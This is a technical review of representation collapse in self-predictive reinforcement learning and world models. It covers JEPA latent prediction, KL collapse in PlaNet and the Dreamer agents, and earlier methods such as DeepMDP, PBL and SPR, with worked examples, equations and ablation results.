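# Collapse in self-predictive representation learning for reinforcement learning agents and world models

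## What latent self-prediction is and how it collapses

Latent self-prediction trains the part of an agent that turns raw observations, such as camera images, into compact internal representations. One neural network encodes the current observation, another predicts the representation of the next observation, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual representations. Researchers use the method for agents that learn from reward and for world models, which are learned models of how an environment responds to actions. Its well-known defect is that the encoder can give every observation the same representation, which makes the next representation perfectly predictable but leaves it with no information. Researchers call this outcome, and several milder versions of it, collapse.

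### Agents, values and world models

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent to choose actions that bring reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard setting, the Markov decision process. When the agent takes an action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. "Markov" means that, given s and a, the probabilities of s′ and r don't depend on anything earlier. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

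The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state under its policy. It satisfies the recursive Bellman equation, which sets V(s) equal to the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Temporal-difference learning turns this equation into a training rule. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward it received and s′ is the next state. This target itself contains an estimate, and learning an estimate from another estimate is called bootstrapping.

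In most tasks of interest, the agent receives an observation o rather than the state itself. If o is a single image, for example, it does not show speeds or hidden objects. An encoder is a network that maps an observation, or a history of observations, to a vector called the latent state, or latent. A predictor is a network that maps a latent and an action to a prediction of the next latent. Together they form a world model, because applying the predictor repeatedly gives an imagined outcome for a sequence of actions.

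*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) sorts world models by their training target. PlaNet and Dreamer reconstruct the observation, control-oriented models predict rewards or values, and joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the latent of a future observation without reconstructing the input. The objection to reconstruction is that it can favor details that don't matter for control. Murphy notes that a model with limited capacity may use it on the background rather than on a small moving object the agent has to control, because modeling the background lowers the squared error more reliably.

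### The loss and its trivial solution

Write f for the encoder and g for the predictor. The self-prediction loss is the average squared distance between the predicted latent and the encoded next observation:

L = E ‖g(f(o), a) − f(o′)‖²

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a JEPA of the same name from pixels with this loss and one added penalty. Many of the 2026 experiments on collapse start from this model.

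If the encoder returns the same vector c for every observation and the predictor returns c for every action, each term of the loss becomes ‖c − c‖², which is zero. A squared distance cannot be negative, so the constant encoder achieves the lowest possible loss in every environment and on every dataset.

Temporal-difference learning also bootstraps, but it has no such constant solution. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo et al., 2022) attributes the difference to the reward. A constant value function V = c satisfies the Bellman equation only if the expected reward is (1 − γ)c in every state, so it fails in any environment where expected reward differs between states. The self-prediction loss contains no reward or other quantity from outside the encoder, so nothing in it rules out a constant representation.

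### A two-state example

That a bad solution exists does not mean that training will find it. In the simplest case it does. Let the state x be +1 or −1, and let it flip sign with probability 0.1 at each step. There are no actions. The encoder multiplies x by a number w, so the latent is wx, and the predictor multiplies the latent by a number p. The loss is

L = E[(pwx − wx′)²] = w²(p² − 2p·E[xx′] + 1)

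The product xx′ is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 0.8, and

L = w²(p² − 1.6p + 1) = w²((p − 0.8)² + 0.36)

The best predictor is p = 0.8, which leaves a loss of 0.36w². The 0.36 is the variance of the next state given the present one, which no predictor can reduce, but shrinking w still lowers the loss. The slope of 0.36w² is 0.72w, so ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies w by 0.928 at each step. Starting from 1, w falls to 0.47 after ten steps and about 0.0006 after a hundred, and it tends to zero. All of this slope comes through the target wx′, which is why it helps to treat the target as a constant during the update (a stop-gradient).

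The loss divided by the variance of the latent, w², is 0.36 at every step, so the predictions have not improved. The loss fell only because the scale of the latent shrank. A falling self-prediction loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything.

Choosing another p does not help either, since the bracket is at least 0.36 for every p. This is because x flips at random. If x never flipped, the loss would be w²(p − 1)², and the pull towards zero would last only until p reached 1. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that the squared loss is an upper bound on the error in predicting the expected next latent, and that the two are equal when the environment is deterministic. Large networks on complicated tasks always leave some prediction error, so in practice the pull rarely disappears.

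### How a planner uses the latent

The planner of Maes and colleagues starts from an image of the present scene and an image of the goal, which the encoder turns into latents z₁ and z_g. The planner draws candidate action sequences at random, applies the predictor step by step to each, and scores each sequence by the squared distance ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² between the last predicted latent and the goal latent. It keeps the sequences with the smallest distances, draws new candidates that resemble them, and repeats. This search procedure is called the cross-entropy method. The agent executes the first few actions of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again.

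The planner here relies only on distances between latents. It has no reward or other measure of success to use if those distances are wrong.

### Complete, dimensional and selective collapse

Under complete collapse, all observations receive nearly the same latent. If every latent is exactly c, the start and the goal share that latent and the predictor returns c after any action, so every candidate plan has a predicted distance of zero from the goal. The search then keeps a few plans arbitrarily, and the agent in effect acts at random.

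Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, produced the failure on purpose by removing the penalty from LeWorldModel. Prediction error five model steps ahead fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002. Planning success fell too:

| Task | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| PushT (push a block into a target position) | 92% | 2% |
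| TwoRoom (navigate between two rooms) | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher (move a two-joint arm to a target pose) | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from one run of 50 episodes, so each has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, and Min and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration. The PushT drop is far too large to be due to chance. The 40% and 48% need some explanation, because a planner whose costs are all equal should do no better than random actions. Some episodes are probably easy. It may also matter that the latents were only nearly identical. In the two-state example, a smaller w multiplies every cost by the same factor, so the ranking of plans stays the same until the predictor's errors exceed the remaining differences between costs.

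Dimensional collapse occurs when latents vary in only a few of the available directions. Ni and colleagues observed it in agents that controlled simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agents' latents had 50 dimensions, and the encoders started at full rank, meaning that all 50 were in use. When the gradient also flowed through the prediction target, the rank fell to a low level and the agents earned lower returns. The loss of rank was worse on tasks with more observation variables, and much milder when no gradient flowed through the target. The encoders also learned from reward, which is presumably why they did not collapse completely.

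In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for partial collapse. They study a linear JEPA whose encoder is close to outputting zero for every input. Along each direction, one force pushes the encoder away from zero and another pulls it back. The direction grows if the first force is stronger and otherwise decays. Under their assumptions, the number of growing directions limits the rank that can emerge, so collapse is complete when no direction grows. Experiments on more than 800 configurations of a JEPA for tabular data confirmed the predicted boundary.

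In selective collapse, states that differ in ways that matter for the task or for safety have the same latent or nearly the same one. This is harder to notice because the latents are well spread overall. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) built a small world with two balls. One bounces around on its own; the other moves only when the agent acts, and the agent has to bring it to a target. They trained LeWorldModel with its penalty in place and compared distances between latents with distances between ball positions. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the free ball and −0.0008 for the ball the agent controls. Four-step plans succeeded 1.1% of the time. When they added a small network that had to recover features of the balls' positions from the latent during training, success rose to 92.4%.

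The correlation alone would be weak evidence. On Reacher and Cube, the unmodified model of Zhu and colleagues had correlations of 0.010 and 0.020 and still succeeded in 84.8% and 66.4% of episodes, so a latent can support planning even when its overall distances do not track position. The stronger evidence from the two-ball world is that planning failed and that a loss on position fixed it. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) reports a similar case with cups. Each anti-collapse mechanism it compared, using the same encoder, predictor and data, left tipped cups mixed with upright ones in the latent space.

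### Families of remedy

Five families of remedy are in use, and many systems combine them.

- Stop-gradient and target networks: the encoder's update treats the target latent as a constant, which often comes from a target network, a slowly updated copy of the encoder whose weights are usually an exponential moving average (EMA) of the encoder's own.
- Grounded losses: the latent must also predict something that the environment supplies, such as pixels, rewards or the action taken, and a constant latent cannot do this when the quantity varies.
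- Contrastive losses: the model must pick the true match out of a set of alternatives, and a constant latent does no better than chance.
- Variance or distribution penalties: an added term grows when the latents bunch together or depart from a chosen distribution.
- Frozen encoders: the designer takes an encoder that has already learned from other data and never updates it, so the prediction loss cannot reshape it.

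A grounded loss can prevent collapse on its own. *VPFlow* (2026) is a planner that learns from a fixed dataset. Training its architecture on latent prediction drove the error to near zero on a cube task, but the agent never reached the goal. Training the same architecture to predict value prevented the collapse. *No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, 2026) combines grounding with contrast. The model must identify, among the actions in the training batch, the one that produced each pair of successive latents. A collapsed encoder provably fails at this, under assumptions about the action space and what the observations reveal.

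Penalties can target particular kinds of collapse. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) uses two penalties from an earlier method, VICReg. The first penalises any latent dimension whose standard deviation falls below a margin, which counters complete collapse. The second penalises covariance between dimensions, which counters dimensional collapse. LeWorldModel uses SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the whole distribution of latents towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve of equal width in every direction.

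Each family of methods has a drawback. Maes and colleagues point out that training with a stop-gradient and a moving-average target does not in general minimise any well-defined objective. They also note that a frozen encoder limits the latent to what its earlier training captured, and that the VICReg-based world model PLDM needs a seven-term loss. Methods that rely on rewards are limited because many datasets lack them.

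*AVL-JEPA* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that most of these methods act on global statistics of the latents, such as variance, rank and covariance, and those statistics do not determine which information the latents keep. Suppose the two-state example has a second variable y, also +1 or −1, which is independent of x and flips with probability 0.01. Suppose also that the task needs x and that a penalty holds the variance of a one-dimensional latent at 1. A latent equal to x then has a prediction loss of 0.36, while a latent equal to y has a loss of 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04. Training therefore favours y, and the latent keeps a variance of 1 but carries no information about x. Too few dimensions cannot be the whole explanation in the two-ball world, though, because the latent there had 128.

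## KL collapse in stochastic world models, from PlaNet in 2018 to Dreamer

PlaNet and the Dreamer agents that followed it also predict their own latents, but they treat the next latent as random. Their world model computes one probability distribution for the next latent before the observation arrives and another after. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. They can also become equal because the encoder has stopped using the observation, a failure called KL collapse.

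### The recurrent state-space model

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced PlaNet, an agent that learns simulated control tasks from camera images. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), and Dreamer later adopted the same design. Each time step has four stages:

1. A recurrent network computes a memory vector from the previous memory, the previous random latent and the previous action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). This stage is deterministic.
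2. From hₜ alone, another network computes the prior p(zₜ | hₜ), a distribution over the new random latent zₜ.
3. The encoder takes hₜ and the image oₜ and computes the posterior q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ). The model draws zₜ from it.
4. A decoder reconstructs the image from hₜ and zₜ, and a further network predicts the reward rₜ from them.

PlaNet's latent state consists of a memory hₜ with 200 units and a random latent zₜ with 30 dimensions, each with a Gaussian distribution. Future images aren't available during planning, so the model skips the encoder and draws each zₜ from the prior. The planner is again the cross-entropy method, but here it searches for action sequences with a high predicted reward.

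The loss at each step is

L = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

The two logarithms measure how badly the model reconstructs the image and predicts the reward. The KL divergence is the average of ln q − ln p over latents drawn from q. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

PlaNet needs both the deterministic and random parts of its latent state. On six control tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that a version with only the deterministic part did not learn. A version with only the random part also performed worse than the full model, which fits their argument that repeated random draws make it hard to retain information for long.

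The RSSM also forces all information about the image to pass through the random draw of zₜ. As a result, the model cannot copy the image straight to the decoder, and if the posterior does not depend on the image, neither zₜ nor any later memory contains information about it.

### Two ways to lower the KL

Averaged over the images that can follow a given memory, the KL term splits into two parts:

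E KL[q ‖ p] = I(zₜ; oₜ | hₜ) + KL[q̄(zₜ | hₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

Here q̄ is the posterior averaged over those images, so the KL on the right measures how poorly the prior predicts the latents that occur. Improving the prior removes this part without removing information about the image from zₜ. The mutual information I measures, in nats, how much information zₜ contains about the image beyond what the memory already determines. Training can reduce it by making zₜ depend less on the image.

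In the two-state example, where x flips with probability 0.1 at each step, suppose the posterior identifies x with certainty. If the prior gives each value a probability of one half, the KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Once the prior has learned the flip probability, the average KL falls to 0.33 nats. No prior can do better, because the flips are unpredictable. The KL can reach zero only if the posterior equals the prior whatever the image shows, which makes zₜ a guess that ignores the current image.

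Unlike in complete collapse, latents that are guesses still vary because the model samples them at random, so checking their variance would not reveal the problem. A KL of zero does not prove collapse, because in a fully predictable environment a good prior can match an informative posterior.

Whether emptying the posterior lowers the total loss depends on the decoder. PlaNet's decoder is a Gaussian with variance 1, so its loss is half the squared pixel error plus a constant. Suppose x appears in the image as one pixel with brightness +0.5 or −0.5. With an empty posterior, the decoder's best prediction is 0, which adds 0.125 to the loss at each step. An informative posterior makes the reconstruction exact but adds 0.33 nats of KL, so the empty posterior gives the lower total loss. If x changed three pixels, the empty posterior would add 0.375, and the informative one would give the lower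 total. Whether the model keeps a fact therefore depends on how many pixels the fact affects and by how much, regardless of its importance for the task.

### The same failure in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has the same parts without the time steps. Its encoder computes a distribution over codes for one input, its decoder reconstructs the input from a code drawn from that distribution, and a KL term pulls the distribution towards a fixed prior. Posterior collapse occurs when the distribution equals the prior for every input, typically because the decoder can model the data well enough without the code. The DreamerV2 paper describes the world model as a sequential VAE whose prior changes over time. The memory hₜ increases the risk of collapse because it gives the decoder information besides the code to predict from.

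*Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) describes posterior collapse in sequence models as degeneration into a deterministic predictor. To show that its own model avoided this, it reports that the KL settled above zero and that changing the random latent during a prediction changed the predicted motion. The KL value is weak evidence because, as the decomposition shows, a poor prior alone can keep it above zero. The changes in motion are better evidence that the model used the latent, though they do not show how much information the latent carried about the observation.

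### Free nats, KL balancing and free bits

To counter collapse, PlaNet used max(3, KL) as the KL term in its training loss. This term has no gradient when the KL is below 3 nats, so the posterior can carry that much information, called free nats, without being pulled towards the prior. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) kept this setting for the first Dreamer, which replaced PlaNet's planner with a policy trained on imagined sequences of latents.

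A Gaussian example shows how a floor works. For a posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ and a standard normal prior,

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the KL is about 0.82 nats. Under a floor of one nat, the loss is 1 and its gradient is zero, so it does not move the posterior towards the prior. With μ = 2, the KL is about 2.32 nats and the gradient with respect to the mean is 2. If σ stays at 0.5, the loss reduces the mean until it reaches about 1.17, where the KL is one nat. Under PlaNet's floor of three nats, the gradient would be zero for both posteriors.

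The floor's drawback is that the prior also gets no gradient below it and stops improving. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DreamerV2, replaced free nats with KL balancing. This method computes the KL twice, once with a stop-gradient on the posterior to train only the prior, with a weight of 0.8, and once with a stop-gradient on the prior to train only the posterior, with a weight of 0.2. The paper's reason was that a prior is hard to learn, and pulling the posterior towards a poorly trained prior damages the posterior. PlaNet had already included a similar asymmetry in an optional loss on predictions several steps ahead, which moved the predictions towards the posteriors and never the reverse. The final PlaNet agent did not need that loss.

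DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses two copies of the KL term with separate weights. The dynamics loss trains the prior, and the representation loss trains the posterior. DreamerV3 clips both from below at one nat, a technique known as free bits, to avoid a "degenerate solution" in which the latents are easy to predict but contain too little about the inputs.

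The following table multiplies out the published settings, including DreamerV2's overall KL weight of 0.1 on Atari games and 1 on continuous control.

| Agent | Random latent | Floor | KL weight on the prior | KL weight on the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Gaussian | 3 nats | 1 | 1 |
| DreamerV1 | Gaussian | 3 nats | 1 | 1 |
| DreamerV2, Atari | categorical | none | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| DreamerV2, continuous control | categorical | none | 0.8 | 0.2 |
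| DreamerV3 | categorical | 1 nat | 1 | 0.1 |

The separate weights matter because how strongly the posterior should be pulled toward the prior depends on the images. Detailed 3D scenes contain much that is irrelevant to control, so they benefit from a strong pull. In games with static backgrounds, a few pixels may decide the outcome, and a strong pull removes information about them from the posterior. Earlier agents needed a different KL weight for each kind of environment. DreamerV3 uses the same weights for all of them, which its developers credit to combining free bits with a small representation loss.

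The one-pixel example suggests why the floor alone would not be enough. When x flips, the KL at that step is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, which exceeds a one-nat floor by 1.30. Flips occur on a tenth of steps, so the average excess is 0.13 nats, slightly more than the 0.125 by which an accurate reconstruction reduces the loss. With a KL weight of 0.1, the excess adds only 0.013, so the informative posterior gives a clearly lower loss than a collapsed one. The floor removes the KL penalty for routine observations, but rare events still incur one because the prior gives them a low probability.

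The floor is also small compared with the latent's capacity. DreamerV2 uses 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each, which can carry up to 32 × ln 32, or about 111 nats. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies that DreamerV3's one-nat floor applies after summing the KL over all the categorical variables, so in a latent of that size it would exempt less than 1% of the capacity from the KL penalty. Information beyond that has to improve reconstruction enough to offset the penalty.

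DreamerV3 also guards against sudden spikes in the KL by making every categorical distribution a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform distribution. With 32 classes, each class then has a prior probability of at least about 0.0003, which limits the KL of each variable to roughly 8 nats.

### What the ablations found

In the DreamerV2 paper, Hafner and colleagues ran ablations on 55 Atari games, each changing one part of a slightly earlier version of the agent. Their preferred measure divides each score by the human world record, caps the result at 1 and averages over games.

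| Version of DreamerV2 | Average share of the world record, capped | Median score relative to a human gamer |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.25 | 1.64 |
| Reward prediction does not train the latents | 0.24 | 1.68 |
| Gaussian latents in place of categorical ones | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| No KL balancing | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Image reconstruction does not train the latents | 0.01 | 0.04 |

KL balancing improved results on 44 games and worsened them on 6. This is good evidence that KL balancing helps, but not that the agent had collapsed without it, because a less accurate prior would also make imagined training worse. Removing the reconstruction gradient had a much larger effect. Scores fell on 51 of the 55 games, and the agent learned almost nothing useful even though it could still learn from rewards.

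Reconstruction is also biased towards large objects, as the one-pixel example predicts. DreamerV2 did clearly worse than earlier agents on only one game, Video Pinball. Its developers suggest this is because the ball, the most important object in the game, occupies a single pixel, but they did not test this explanation.

Hafner and colleagues had already compared three ways of training DreamerV1's latents on control tasks. All three kept the KL term and reward prediction. One added image reconstruction, another added a contrastive loss over the images in the batch, and the third added nothing. Reconstruction did best on most tasks, the contrastive loss solved about half of them, and reward prediction alone was not sufficient. They included the contrastive loss's comparison with other images explicitly to prevent collapse, so its weaker results do not show that the latents were empty. They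 mention a known limit on how much information a contrastive loss can extract efficiently.

Hafner and colleagues ran ablations of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. Of the robustness techniques they had added, the KL objective contributed the most on average, although each technique mattered on only some tasks. Performance again depended mainly on reconstruction, and rewards improved it further on some tasks.

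### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Dreamer does not usually collapse with its published settings in the environments its developers chose. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, which an agent whose latents carried no information could not do. The recent evidence of collapse comes from more random environments, from larger latents and from agents without a decoder.

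Chance events are difficult because a posterior that encodes their outcome must diverge from the prior. If a game deals one of K equally likely cards and the posterior identifies the card, the average KL at that step is at least ln K. For six cards this is 1.79 nats, which is above DreamerV3's floor, so the representation loss keeps pulling the posterior towards a prior that cannot predict the card. The bound also provides a test for lost information, since an average KL below ln K at the deal means that zₜ does not fully identify the card.

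Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, adapted Dreamer to two-player games with hidden information and chance. They found that DreamerV3's KL balancing can cause posterior collapse in stochastic environments. They kept DreamerV3's KL weights in every game except Leduc poker, a small poker variant, where they demonstrated failures of the KL balancing loss, and they left the problem open. Their agent still learned faster than model-free methods early in training across five games, so this kind of world model can be useful in games of chance despite the vulnerability.

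Murphy lists several successors to Dreamer, such as TransDreamer and STORM, that replace its recurrent network with a transformer. In *DreamFormer*, Kotb, Weber and colleagues (2026) built such a model for robot manipulation and doubled the latent from 32 to 64 categorical variables with 32 classes each. Early in training, the posterior put nearly all its probability on one class per variable, and much of the larger latent space went unused. The researchers added a loss term that rewards entropy in the posterior.

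A near-deterministic posterior has not necessarily collapsed, because the chosen class would carry the maximum amount of information if it changed with the image. The unused latent space points to lost capacity, so the case is closer to dimensional collapse than to KL collapse. Adding latent variables evidently does not ensure that the model uses them.

### Dreamer without its decoder

The decoder's loss is computed against real observations, so it limits collapse by penalizing the posterior for losing information needed for reconstruction. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) calls this an implicit anti-collapse signal. As usual with reconstruction, the drawback is that the model also has to model irrelevant pixels.

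Without the decoder, the latent needs information about the environment only to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The KL term then acts as the self-prediction loss, with the prior as the prediction and the posterior as the target. If the posterior is the same for every image and the prior matches it, the KL is zero, just as the squared loss is zero for a constant encoder. The reward loss penalizes this solution when rewards differ between states, but many tasks give a reward only rarely.

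Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, removed the reconstruction loss from DreamerV3 and kept the KL terms. They tested the agent in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to achievements that an agent rarely unlocks. The agent scored 3.2%, compared with a published score of 14.5% for DreamerV3. This is consistent with collapse, but the score alone doesn't show whether the latent is empty or contains only what helps to predict rewards.

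Removing the decoder also makes training more sensitive to the KL weights. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) trains its latents by predicting actions and values instead of images. With DreamerV3's default weights, it learned more slowly on some tasks. Without the KL term that pulls the posterior toward the prior, it learned faster at first but became unstable later. Setting that term's weight to 0.05, half of DreamerV3's value, sped up learning without the instability. Other decoder-free variants add a loss to prevent collapse, such as the one *R2-Dreamer* uses to reduce redundancy between features.

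Hauri and Zenke replaced the decoder with another latent prediction. Their encoder turns the image into a deterministic vector, and a separate network predicts this vector from the memory hₜ. The target has a stop-gradient, and the predictor has a higher learning rate than the encoder. The Crafter score rose to 16.2%, matching DreamerV3 within the spread between runs, but the total reward was somewhat lower (9.8 against 11.7). When reward prediction no longer trained the latents, the score was still 12.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on rewards.

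With the new prediction loss but no KL terms, the score fell to 6.3%. This could happen without collapse, because only the KL terms train the prior, and the policy learns from imagined latents drawn from that prior.

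## The first agents trained on their own latent predictions, 2018 to 2021

Other agents had run into the same problem several years before decoder-free Dreamer. From 2018 on, researchers added latent prediction as an extra training signal to agents that already learned from reward. The reward gave the encoder a gradient towards informative latents, but it was not always strong enough to prevent collapse.

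### Rewards against the transition loss

In *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, François-Lavet, Bengio and colleagues (2018) trained one encoder to support predictions of values, rewards and the next latent. The other losses prevented complete collapse in practice, but the loss for predicting the next latent, which they called the transition loss, still pushed the encoder to discard information. This pressure acted mainly on states many steps away from any reward, where little opposed it.

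To prevent collapse, they added a penalty on pairs of stored states, exp(−C‖f(s₁) − f(s₂)‖), where C is a positive constant. The penalty equals 1 when two latents coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. Another term kept the latents within a bounded region. In a small labyrinth without rewards, the transition loss and these penalties were enough to learn a sensible two-dimensional map from 5,000 random moves.

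Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, gave latent prediction a theoretical justification. A DeepMDP consists of an encoder f, a reward model and a transition model. It has two losses:

- The reward loss L_R is the absolute difference between the actual reward and the reward predicted from the latent and action.
- The transition loss L_P is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted distribution of the next latent and the actual one. This is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

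The experiments assumed deterministic environments. L_P is then simply the distance between the predicted latent and the encoded next observation.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and let Q̄ be the same quantity computed inside the model. If L_R and L_P are the largest losses over all states and actions, then

|Q − Q̄| ≤ (L_R + γK·L_P) / (1 − γ)

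Here K limits how much the model's value can change per unit of distance between latents. At each step, the reward is wrong by at most L_R, and the error in the predicted next latent changes the discounted value by at most γK·L_P. Summing these errors over all future steps with discount γ gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). Gelada and colleagues also proved that two states with the same latent differ in value by at most twice this bound. So if both losses are zero everywhere, states with different values never share a latent.

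With a constant encoder, L_P is zero and the guarantee depends entirely on the reward loss. Neural networks are trained to minimise average losses, for which a matching bound limits the average value error. Suppose the reward is 1 on one step in a thousand and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.99. A collapsed model that always predicts a reward of 0 has an average reward loss of 0.001. The bound then allows an average value error of 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, which is also the average true value, so the model satisfies the guarantee while assigning every state a value of zero.

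Gelada and colleagues found that the two losses had opposing effects in DonutWorld, a simulated circular track where an agent earns reward by moving clockwise. Early in training, the transition loss pushed all latents close to zero. The reward loss later spread them out, and the two-dimensional latent recovered the agent's position from images. In a version with four identical tracks, the model mapped corresponding positions on different tracks to the same latent. This does no harm there because those positions have equal values, but it discards information that a task would need if it depended on which track the agent was on.

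On Atari games, the reward loss was too weak to prevent collapse. When the researchers trained an encoder only on the two DeepMDP losses and learned values from its latents without updating it further, the latents collapsed to zero. Larger batches, which contained more varied rewards, did not prevent this. Adding image reconstruction raised performance only to about the level of an encoder with random, untrained weights.

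The results were much better when value learning also trained the encoder. In that setting, latent prediction improved scores on most of 60 Atari games and worked better than reconstructing the current image or predicting the next one. The transition loss alone did as well as the transition and reward losses together, which suggests that value learning was preventing collapse in place of the reward loss.

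### Predicting in both directions

DeepMDP let the gradient flow through the prediction target. Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning*, blocked it. Their method, Predictions of Bootstrapped Latents (PBL), is for environments in which a single observation does not reveal the full state. A recurrent network compresses the history into an agent state Bₜ. A second recurrent network starts from Bₜ and reads only the next k actions, which gives Bₜ,ₖ. A separate encoder maps each observation oₜ to a latent Zₜ. There are two losses:

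- Forward prediction: ‖g(Bₜ,ₖ) − Zₜ₊ₖ‖² trains the recurrent networks to predict the latents of future observations.
- Reverse prediction: ‖g′(Zₜ) − Bₜ‖² trains the observation encoder to predict the agent state at the same time step.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that must find a key to unlock a door. Every history that ends at an unlocked door includes finding the key, so reverse prediction encourages the latent of the unlocked door to contain information about the key. Forward prediction then trains earlier agent states to predict that latent.

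Both losses would still be zero if B and Z were constant. Guo and colleagues hypothesised that training moves away from this solution because the networks start with random weights. Each target is then a random function of its input, so predicting it requires information about the observation or history. As one representation improves, it becomes a more informative target for the other.

To test whether Predictions of Bootstrapped Latents (PBL) was collapsing, Guo et al. (2020) added a grounded loss, whose target was a fixed random projection of the observation. The agent's performance did not change, and they took this as a sign that PBL was already stable. The evidence is indirect, because reward also trained the agent state and could have prevented collapse by itself.

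Another experiment removed that confounder by training an agent only on the prediction losses as it moved randomly around a room containing a red cube. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate network that reads a representation without changing it, to locate the cube. The probe was much more accurate with PBL's agent state than with a state trained only to predict random projections. PBL's state also retained the cube's position better after the agent had looked away. PBL's state had therefore not collapsed completely, since a completely collapsed state could not have contained this information.

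PBL outperformed the other auxiliary losses tested on DMLab-30, a set of 30 navigation and puzzle tasks in 3D. Its scores rose as it predicted further ahead, with diminishing gains. When the only targets were random projections, predicting further ahead made no difference, so the benefit depended on learning the targets. None of the auxiliary losses helped much on Atari, where a few frames usually reveal most of the state.

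### Self-Predictive Representations

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, used a single encoder and a copy of it. Their method, SPR, adds latent prediction to Rainbow, an agent that learns Q-values and has no world model. SPR trains on short sequences of past observations and actions:

1. The online encoder maps the current observation, a stack of four grey images, to a latent zₜ. This latent is a 7 × 7 grid with 64 features at each position.
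2. A convolutional transition model predicts the next latent from the current latent and action. It repeats this five times, each time starting from its own last prediction: ẑₜ₊ₖ₊₁ = h(ẑₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ).
3. The target encoder maps the five observations that actually followed to target latents. No gradient flows through it. Its weights follow the rule θ_target ← τθ_target + (1 − τ)θ_online.
4. Projection heads map the predicted and target latents to smaller vectors. A linear prediction head then turns each projected prediction into an estimate ŷ of the projected target ỹ.
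5. The loss is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between ŷ and ỹ over the five steps.

The total loss is the Q-learning loss plus twice the SPR loss, and both train the online encoder. The online projection head is the first layer of the network that computes Q-values, so the SPR loss also trains that layer. The agent does not use the transition model to plan. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the loss and notes that it needs neither reconstruction nor negative samples (the wrong alternatives in a contrastive loss).

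SPR can also use data augmentation, which shifts each image by up to four pixels and slightly changes its intensity. The encoder must produce latents that stay predictable despite these changes. With augmentation, the researchers set τ to 0, which makes the target encoder identical to the online encoder apart from the stop-gradient. Without augmentation, they set τ to 0.99, so the target moves 1% of the way towards the online encoder at each update. They also used dropout, which randomly disables half the units in each encoder layer.

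The cosine loss prevents one form of collapse because it ignores the length of a vector, so shrinking every latent does not reduce it. In the two-state example, where the latent is wx, the average cosine similarity is 0.8 for any positive w and p. But if the encoder can also add a constant b greater than w, both latents become positive and the similarity reaches its maximum of 1, even though the prediction of x has not improved. Constant latents still minimise the loss, and SPR relies on the stop-gradient and Q-learning to avoid them.

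### What the SPR ablations show

Schwarzer and colleagues tested SPR on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 steps of experience per game, or about two hours of play. They averaged SPR's results over ten runs per game and used human-normalised scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human expert. SPR's median score across the games was 0.415, compared with 0.268 for the best earlier method, and SPR outscored the expert on seven games.

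The following versions all used augmentation.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| Predicts one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| No stop-gradient on the target | 0.515 | 0.278 |
| No prediction over time | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| Five-step contrastive loss instead | 0.506 | 0.172 |
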